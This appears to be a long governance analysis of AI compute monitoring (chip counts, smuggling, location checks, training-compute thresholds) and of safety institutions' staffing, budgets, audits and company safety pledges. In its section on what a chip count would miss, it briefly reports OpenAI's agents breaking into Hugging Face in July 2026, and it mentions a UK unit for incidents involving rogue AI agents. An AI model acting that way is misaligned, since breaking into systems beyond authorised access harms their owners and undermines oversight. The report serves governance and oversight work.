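The factor of 1.74 allows for the memory, networking and other equipment around each chip. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would hold about 57,000 chips if each used 1,000 watts. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the real number would probably be between 41,000 and 80,000. This range assumes that the analysts are right about the type of chip, which they often have to guess from what the owner is thought to have bought.

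The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, but a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own chips.

Permits and company statements help to catch such mistakes. An air-quality permit lists a site's backup generators, whose capacity often matches the site's peak power, though less often at the newest giant sites. Permits also describe plans, which may change. Companies sometimes publish a site's power or number of chips. These figures are usually the best evidence available, but companies choose what to publish. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

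### What share of the world's compute the public can see

No comprehensive dataset of AI supercomputers existed when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) appeared. The paper collected public information on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Later that year Epoch AI opened its data-centre database with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's stock, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 6 November the estimate was 45 percent.

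That is fast progress, but Epoch's 90 percent interval for the November figure runs from 30 to 78 percent. A funder who had paid for 60 percent coverage could not tell whether Epoch had reached it. The denominator of the coverage figure is Epoch's own estimate of chip sales. Epoch also uses its ownership estimates, which draw on the sales data, to guess which chips most sites contain. Errors in the sales data can therefore affect both the numerator and the denominator, so comparing the two would not necessarily expose them.

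Each extra percentage point of coverage now takes more sites. The first 13 sites added 15 points, or roughly one site per point. The next 73 added 29 points, or about two and a half sites per point. This comparison is rough because the listed sites also grew and Epoch deliberately added smaller sites abroad. Epoch says that many data centres under 100 megawatts remain unlisted and could add up to a significant share of the world's compute.

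Coverage also falls if Epoch doesn't keep its list of sites up to date. World capacity grew about 2.6 times in the latest year for which Epoch gives a figure. If the listed sites had stopped growing and Epoch had added none, 45 percent coverage would have fallen to 17 percent in a year. The actual fall is smaller because much new capacity goes into sites that are already listed. It would be smaller still if AI progress slowed and companies built less, so this is one of the few targets that would become easier to meet in slow decades.

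### Smuggled chips

A count is most likely to miss chips that somebody is hiding. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This figure combines two estimates. One starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that such cases reveal roughly a quarter of the real total, a rate influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. That would imply more than 1.1 million, but Epoch lowers the estimate to about 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, which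 gives about 700,000.

The evidence behind both estimates is thin. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the documented total. The detection rate could be from 10 to 80 percent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, made an earlier estimate of the grey market by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. From these it estimated a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch adapted CNAS's model for its resale estimate.

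Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. A census could therefore count 97 percent of the world's chips and still miss the smuggled ones, which matter most for export controls. A coverage target should include a separate figure for each major country.

Megaspeed also shows how a physical inventory can reveal unaccounted-for chips. By late 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

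### Checking location on the chip

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's key. A slow reply therefore proves very little, because the cause might be smuggling or a congested network, and a chip that stays offline sends no reply.

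*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, combines communication delays with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to install the tool. It will also inspect some chips in person after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

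The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, 100,000 chips would be about 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's. Nvidia runs the tool but also earns money from the sales the tool is meant to police.

### The state of the rules

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would require a "security mechanism" on exported AI chips to show whether someone has diverted them. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version does not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead. In early December Congress was still deciding whether to attach all or part of the bill to the annual defence act. One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress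 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's own tool makes it hard to argue that basic checks are infeasible, though smugglers have much more reason to defeat a check than the customers who use the tool now.

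In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out two weaknesses in the committee's text. Periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could know when to expect one and move chips back beforehand. The timetable is also slow. Basic mechanisms would be due a year after the law passes, but stronger ones might not be compulsory for about four years.

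Another American rule covers advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example in Malaysia, instead of smuggling. Location checks cannot detect this. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, and they are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later takes on such customers. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size uses roughly one megawatt, and Epoch's coverage becomes poor below about 100 megawatts, so only customer records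 could reveal it. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use would help.

### Legal thresholds in training compute

Some laws measure the compute used to train a model rather than the number of chips. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California's total includes compute used for later fine-tuning.

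A developer can calculate the figure from its hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. A cluster of 750 would need more than five years. When a company publishes the size of its model, outsiders can make their own estimate, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

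6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This puts it above the European threshold and below the American ones. Many leading developers no longer publish these numbers, so regulators depend on what the companies report.

### How a fixed threshold decays

A training threshold loses its meaning as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C₀ takes, after t years,

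C = C₀ / g^t.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / 243, or about 4 × 10^23, after five years. The compute needed falls below the American threshold at once, and below the European one after a little over two years.

Published estimates of g vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every eight months for language models, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The last row of the table is an invented slow case.

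| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Compute needed after five years | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.4 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 6 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 5 × 10^24 | 3.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 7 × 10^24 | 4.4 |
| Slow progress | 1.3 | 3 × 10^25 | 8.8 |

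After five years, the fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Slow progress only delays the decay. The compute needed for the capability falls to 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years if progress is threefold a year, and in about 21 years if it is 1.3-fold. A target that had to last until 2045 would fail at either rate unless someone kept revising it.

These estimates are based on how well models predict text or label images, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also argues that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale. If so, small training runs have gained less than the averages suggest, and the threshold becomes outdated more slowly than the table implies.

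Legislators anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act, and a Californian agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. But lowering a threshold means monitoring much smaller training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, regulators who want to keep a 10^26 FLOP capability from 2026 under supervision in 2031 would have to watch for runs of 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The 750-chip cluster that would need five years for the original run could complete one of these in about eight days.

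### What a complete count would leave out

Inspectors who knew the location of every AI chip in the world still would not know what the chips were doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a census of chips would probably have shown nothing unusual, because a well-known company was using its usual computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly says that the United States government cannot know how China uses its compute without checks on who the customers are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a first attempt to estimate how much compute leading developers devote to research, training and inference (running a finished model), but those estimates do not show what any model is doing.

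Inference weakens the link between training compute and risk, because a model can work on a problem for longer, or a company can run thousands of copies, without any new training that would count towards a threshold. The standard unit, the H100-equivalent, also misses part of the growth in capacity to run AI agents. Epoch found that this capacity grew 4.6 times worldwide in a year, while capacity in eight-bit operations grew 2.6 times, because memory and communication between chips matter more for agents. A count in H100-equivalents would have understated the growth by a factor of 1.8.

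Distributed training makes training runs harder to count. Developers can split a run between several sites, and newer methods reduce how much data the sites need to exchange. The American rule on remote access counts linked data centres together for this reason, but satellite images cannot show that two buildings are working on the same model. Efficient models further weaken the link between physical counts and what models can do, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and acquire some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost.

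Sara Hooker concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds to work as governments intend. Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use training compute as a filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then test those models to decide what the developer must do. Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in the models that took the most compute, so watching the biggest runs can give some warning before smaller developers catch up. Running millions of agents also takes a lot of chips, even if training them did not.

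The supporters' reply is convincing for the next few years but gets weaker with time, since the warning is useful only if somebody acts before the capability becomes cheap. The reply also gives a funder little reason to treat the threshold as a milestone, because a threshold can identify every large model without making any of them safer.

### Privacy and concentration of power

With chip tracking, the American government, and perhaps Nvidia, would know where foreign companies keep their most valuable equipment. Buyers may not trust the system, and attackers could try to break into it. It could also become a way to switch off an ally's computers during a dispute. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and barred features that could disable a chip without due process. These limits partly address these concerns, but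 a later law could remove them once the system existed.

The concern about power is harder to answer. If control over chips works, the few governments and companies that can still get them gain an advantage over everyone else, and a small group alone controlling advanced AI is one of the outcomes that safety funders want to prevent. Sastry and colleagues recognise these dangers and recommend limiting controls to very large amounts of compute, which would leave almost all users unaffected. Threshold decay makes that compromise harder to maintain, because regulators must either follow a given capability down to clusters of 750 chips, which means inspecting universities and ordinary businesses, or stop being able to track it. Slow algorithmic progress would let the compromise last much longer.

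### Verifying an international agreement

Counts of chips would be most useful if governments agreed to limit AI development and each wanted proof that the others were complying. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would use it to repeat short parts of the run and check that they produce the same snapshots. Inspectors would examine only a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a country's declared chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

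Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme also needs a register that tracks chips from the factory. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Reconstructing the record later would be much harder, which is a good reason to start early even if no treaty is expected soon.

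The required coverage depends on what an agreement would prohibit. A draft agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s use about 20 kilowatts and fit in a small room, so satellites could not help find them. A limit on only the largest data centres would be far easier to verify, but it would leave much more activity unrestricted.

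### Ninety percent of chips by 2035

Knowing the location of 90 percent of the world's most powerful AI chips by 2035 is a better-defined goal than most in AI safety. The total number of these chips is an estimate that Epoch publishes and revises openly, as astronomers did with the number of asteroids. But the current estimate of coverage, the share of chips whose location is known, is too uncertain for a payment to depend on it, so a milestone should also limit the uncertainty. For example, a funder could ask for 70 percent coverage by 2030, with a 90 percent interval no more than 20 percentage points wide.

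Outsiders can check much of the work with commercial satellite images and public permits, but they cannot check Nvidia's location data or a cloud company's customer records, which only governments can compel the companies to share. The cost of covering more large sites is fairly predictable, because a funder can multiply the number of sites by the hours of analysis each one needs. Nobody has a comparable figure for small or hidden sites. Acting on the results would cost extra, because the agency that enforces American export controls is short of staff.

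A chip count should remain useful when developers change how they design models, as long as AI runs on specialised hardware and somebody updates the unit. A fixed threshold in training compute would become outdated, so no long-term budget should depend on one. Counting chips does little to reduce harm until a government attaches a rule to the count. Such a rule could stop a prohibited buyer from assembling a large cluster, but it would not prevent harm from an authorised company's own model.

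## Staff, budgets and access at safety institutions

A rule about chips or incidents has little effect unless somebody can enforce it. Institutional capacity is the staff, money, access and legal powers a body has for examining AI systems. A shortage of one can waste the others. Without early access, a hundred skilled evaluators can test only the models the public already uses, and a legal right to inspect a model is little use to an office with nobody who can run the tests. Independence also matters, because if a body cannot publish unwelcome findings, people outside it may never learn them.

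Funders like goals for staff and budgets because they can count posts and salaries every year, and because hiring 50 evaluators doesn't require a theory of how AI works. But staff and budgets are inputs, and a safety institute could double in size without examining any more models.

### The British, American and European institutes

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
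| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent head | About 145, of whom 35 to 40 or so work on safety |
| Money | £66m a year | About $10m a year | €46.5m, by a 2025 comparison |
| Access to models | Before release, by agreement | By agreement | Can demand it |
| Power to punish | None | None | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
| Position | Inside a ministry | Inside the Commerce Department | Inside the European Commission |

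Britain's AI Security Institute has the most money of the safety institutions. It has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion and can give more than £15 million in grants. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not state the period covered. If the money comes on top of the institute's existing budget, it would raise annual spending by about 60 percent if spread over three years, but only 30 percent over six. The same government budget set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). The institute's weakness is that no law requires companies to give it access.

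Sources give different figures for the American centre's budget. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in the two years before. The budget agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million, so that figure is a ceiling. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the current figure as $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. A promise to double the centre's budget could therefore mean $20 million or $30 million, depending on the baseline.

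The president's budget request would raise the centre's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. A House bill would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need.

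The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* notes that it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It met its headcount goal roughly two years late. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). In December, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85. After a year the office had just over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It had passed 140 by the time of a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

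Reaching 140 staff was a poor measure of how many people supervise the most powerful models. The parliamentary reply put the safety unit at more than 40 people, whereas *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 and tportal gives 37. Vacancies or different definitions could explain the gap. When enforcement began, the Commission announced another 38 people for the office (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

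Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites one of the few capacity targets with a date, the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Reaching that from a base of 37 requires growth of about 40 percent a year. If all 38 new people joined the unit, it would have 75 staff, almost half the target. Recruitment is slow, partly because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot compete with AI companies, as Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* explains. Institutes also compete with each other for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two people left the office for the British institute in 2025. A funder who paid each institute for new hires could therefore pay twice for the same person.

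An international network, launched in November 2024, connects these bodies with institutes in countries such as Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya. Its members have jointly tested some models and compared methods, which helps smaller institutes learn. The network had ten founding members, but the number of members is a poor measure of capacity because their budgets differ so much. The American budget is about an eighth of the British one. A better measure would be the number of members that could repeat another member's evaluation and get the same result.

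### How many people work on AI safety

There is no census of AI safety researchers, and counts depend on who qualifies. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up estimated staff numbers at organisations that work on the subject. It estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other roles, such as policy, compared with 300 technical and 100 other staff in 2022. Some of the apparent doubling in technical staff may come from a more complete list of organisations. The method also depends on guesses about teams inside companies, and it easily misses academics who spend only part of their time on safety.

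The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted papers rather than researchers. Using software, it identified about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, around 2 percent of all AI research. Counting their authors would probably give a much larger total than McAleese's, because the articles include work on topics such as robustness and fairness by people who would not call themselves safety researchers.

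A funder could use either method to follow a trend if the definition stayed fixed. Neither method shows how close the count is to the number of researchers the world needs, because nobody knows that number. Both counts can also rise because people relabel their work, which is easy when safety funding is growing quickly.

### A third of research budgets

Some scientists have proposed a spending quota instead of a staffing quota. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that companies are investing heavily in making AI more powerful while only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They based the fraction on a judgement that the two kinds of work should receive comparable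 attention, not on an estimate of what safety requires.

A quota of this kind has a denominator, but both the numerator and the denominator are open to dispute. Suppose a developer spends $9 billion a year on research. The amounts in the table are invented.

| What the developer counts as safety | Total | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and dangerous capabilities | $0.5bn | 6% |
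| The above, plus computer security | $1.5bn | 17% |
| The above, plus training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $3.0bn | 33% |

The developer can meet the quota without changing anything it does. All three definitions are defensible. Stolen models and models that ignore instructions are both dangerous, but a company would pay for most of the security and instruction training anyway, because customers want them. The developer can also shrink the denominator. If it reclassified $4 billion of training costs from research to production, $1.67 billion of safety spending would be enough.

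Foreign aid has had this problem for decades. Britain's 0.7 percent aid law relies on a definition of aid that donor countries agree at the OECD, which lets them count some of the cost of supporting refugees within their own borders. In 2022 Britain counted £3.7 billion this way, about 29 percent of its aid spending. The money met a real need, but most people who supported the target had probably expected it to go abroad.

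An accountant could check that a company spent the money on the projects it named, but deciding whether those projects are safety work requires technical knowledge. Tax authorities need engineers to judge claims for research tax credits for the same reason. The audit would also need to cover computing power, because it is a large part of the cost and a company could charge a training run to any team it liked. The best auditor would be a public body that publishes the categories, decides how to classify disputed projects, and can read the company's payroll and computing logs, but no such body exists for AI.

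Even a quota that companies could partly evade might increase safety spending. A company now spending 6 percent under the narrow definition would have to respond, if only by relabelling some of its work, and public attention would make pure relabelling awkward. A narrower quota would be more useful. A funder could ask for 10 percent to go to research that the company publishes or shares with outside evaluators, and that it would not need in order to sell its products. The figure would still measure effort, and deciding which research a company needs in order to sell its products would take a good deal of judgement.

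### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire. The winter 2025 edition had 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful systems. Eight independent experts read the evidence, graded each company in each area and explained their grades, which the institute then averaged.

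| Company | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for its plans to control very powerful systems. This finding is useful because experts can read a plan and judge whether it is adequate. The overall grades are harder to interpret because they combine what companies do with what they disclose. Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition left out some of the company's safety work. A developer that publishes nothing may deserve a low grade for openness, but outsiders cannot tell whether its models are more dangerous.

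Expert panels also add noise to the grades. If experts typically differ by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, the average of eight experts has a typical error of about 0.2 points. The difference between two years' averages then has a typical error of about 0.3 points, roughly the gap between a C and a C+. A company could rise by that much because more generous reviewers replaced two members of the panel. The indicators have also changed, from 42 in the first edition to 33 and then 35, so the grades do not form a consistent series.

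Critics can fairly add that a group campaigning against the development of superintelligence chooses the questions and the experts. This does not make the grades wrong, and readers can check them using the published reasons. A funder who wanted to use the index for decades could keep a core set of indicators fixed and have several reviewers regrade old evidence each year to detect drift. The funder could also report facts separately from opinions, so that a letter grade does not hide, for example, whether a company has a policy that protects whistleblowers.

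### A target for models examined

A capacity target becomes more informative when it states what the staff must produce. Suppose that companies make 40 major releases a year, that a proper examination takes 60 person-weeks, and that an evaluator works 44 weeks a year. These inputs are illustrative. The number of evaluators is

evaluators = releases × person-weeks per release / weeks worked per year

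= 40 × 60 / 44 = 2,400 / 44 ≈ 55.

| Releases a year | Person-weeks for each | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 55 |
| 80 | 60 | 110 |
| 40 | 90 | 82 |
| 80 | 90 | 164 |
| 80 | 30 | 55 |

If releases double, an institute that keeps its 55 evaluators can examine only half of them, but its headcount and budget won't show the drop. The last row shows how better tools could restore full coverage by halving the work per release. An institute could also reach the same figure by examining each release half as thoroughly.

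As a rough comparison, the 37 people in the EU safety unit in July 2026 could have examined 27 releases a year, or 68 percent of the 40, if they had all worked only on testing models. They also read company documents and answer questions about the law, so the real share would be much lower.

Annual averages also hide when the work arrives. If a company gives evaluators three weeks with a model before release, 60 person-weeks of work requires 20 people at once. A staff of 55 could handle two such models at the same time, but not three. To cope with busy months, an institute needs more staff than it can use in quiet months, and a board looking for savings may mistake the extra staff for waste.

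Evaluator costs can be roughly estimated from the British institute's £66 million budget. Divided among its 100 or more technical staff, the budget comes to at most £660,000 each, including computing, grants and other employees. At that rate, 55 evaluators would cost up to £36 million a year and 110 up to £73 million, which is more than the institute's current budget. The real cost of an extra evaluator is probably lower, because some of these expenses would not double if the number of evaluators did.

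A milestone for 2030 could require an institute to examine 90 percent of major releases before launch and publish a summary of each within two months. Somebody other than the institute and the companies would have to decide which releases are major, or a company could call a large change a minor update. To help detect whether an institute is meeting its quota with shallow tests, the funder could occasionally include a model with a planted fault, without telling the evaluators, and see whether they find it.

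### Auditors from outside government

Governments don't have to employ all the evaluators. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. Both depend on having enough qualified auditors outside government. According to Lawfare, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess leading models, fewer even than the regulators. An audit requirement guarantees customers, which could encourage people to train for the work but could also encourage firms to sell quick audits to companies that only want a certificate.

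The number of registered auditors would be another input. The output is the share of covered developers that have been audited by people who got the access they asked for. Each audit report should list what the auditors requested and what the company refused. Without that list, readers can't tell whether the auditors found no problems because there were none or because they weren't allowed to look everywhere they wanted.

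Auditors' independence also depends on who pays them. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, which gave it little reason to upset its client. A funder could help by paying into a common pool that a public body uses to pay the auditors it assigns, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

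In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company might see problems that a three-week test would miss, such as a pattern in training or a disagreement among staff. That month, leading companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

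The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they can look at equipment and records without an invitation. It also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, to reduce the risk that the inspector becomes too friendly with its managers. An evaluator invited by an AI company has neither of these protections unless the contract provides them.

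Delivery on the pledges has been modest. METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic shows that an outside group can obtain unusually detailed information. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A funder should therefore treat the pledges as commitments to provide capacity, and record for each company how many evaluators have started work, what they can see and whether they can publish without permission.

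Many scientists think voluntary arrangements are inadequate. In October about 400 of them, including Bengio and Hinton, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious incidents. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering errors. Even if he is right, outside engineers may find errors that a developer's own staff no longer notice.

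### What survives a change of government

The American centre shows how quickly capacity can weaken while its budget stays the same. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into a centre that the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation", and has since renamed it again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In 2026 Collin Burns lost the director's job after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months.

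The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told a reporter that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department (ABC News). The centre still received its $10 million during this period. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence, and they may be right, but a larger centre that published nothing would be of little use to a funder trying to judge whether AI was getting safer.

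Britain's institute has fared better. A Conservative government set it up in 2023, and the Labour government elected the next year kept it and increased its funding, but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and shifted its focus towards crime and national security (ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025)). Mint's *AI oversight* says it received £240 million in 2025, which would cover about three and a half years at £66 million a year. That gives managers time to hire people and finish projects, but the money would not last a decade.

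Legal powers probably last longest, because a parliament has to vote to remove them. The EU can keep its right to inspect models through years when public concern about AI is low, but it can also leave the posts responsible for inspections empty. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Voluntary access may end first, since a company can withdraw it without a change in the law and has less reason to grant it when public attention moves elsewhere.

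Published tests and data can outlast the institution that made them. The British institute gives away much of its testing software, so a university or another government could continue using it if the institute closed. Skilled staff are harder to keep. Those who found similar work nearby would stay in the field, but in a long lull many would leave for other subjects. A funder could reduce that loss by supporting teams in two or three countries and paying for some permanent university posts, even if one large institute would be more efficient.

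A slow decade would also have advantages. Companies might offer less extravagant salaries, which would let governments hire better people, and evaluators would have time to learn which of their warnings had been right. These benefits depend on somebody protecting the budget during years without a crisis. A finance ministry might do so if the institute had a record of finding serious faults that companies then fixed, but the number of people employed gives it no reason to.

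On the five tests, a headcount target has no clear denominator unless someone first estimates how much work needs doing. Outsiders can usually count posts, but the disagreement over the EU unit shows that they may not know how many people do the relevant job. The cost of the next hire is easy to estimate. The target should stay relevant as technology changes because every kind of AI will need examiners, although they will need different skills. Meeting it would reduce harm only indirectly, if at all, because an institute could employ every evaluator it wanted and still have no power to delay a dangerous release.

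The share of major releases that an institute examines properly is a better milestone. The total number of major releases can be counted from a public list, and an outsider can check the institute's work by testing whether it finds deliberately planted faults. A pilot would show how much each examination costs, though better tools or more complicated models could change that cost sharply. The target's list of tests would need replacing every few years. Examinations would reduce harm only where a developer acts on the findings or a regulator can force it to, so the milestone should also record how many serious problems evaluators reported and how many the developer fixed before release.

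## Dated safety goals that AI companies set themselves

Some AI companies have set themselves dated safety goals that no law or funder required. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge of 2023 and Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of 2026 are the two with enough of a record to examine. They are the closest thing to a trial of dated safety milestones, but they cover only two firms, and much of the evidence comes from the firms themselves.

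### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team that would try, within four years, to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

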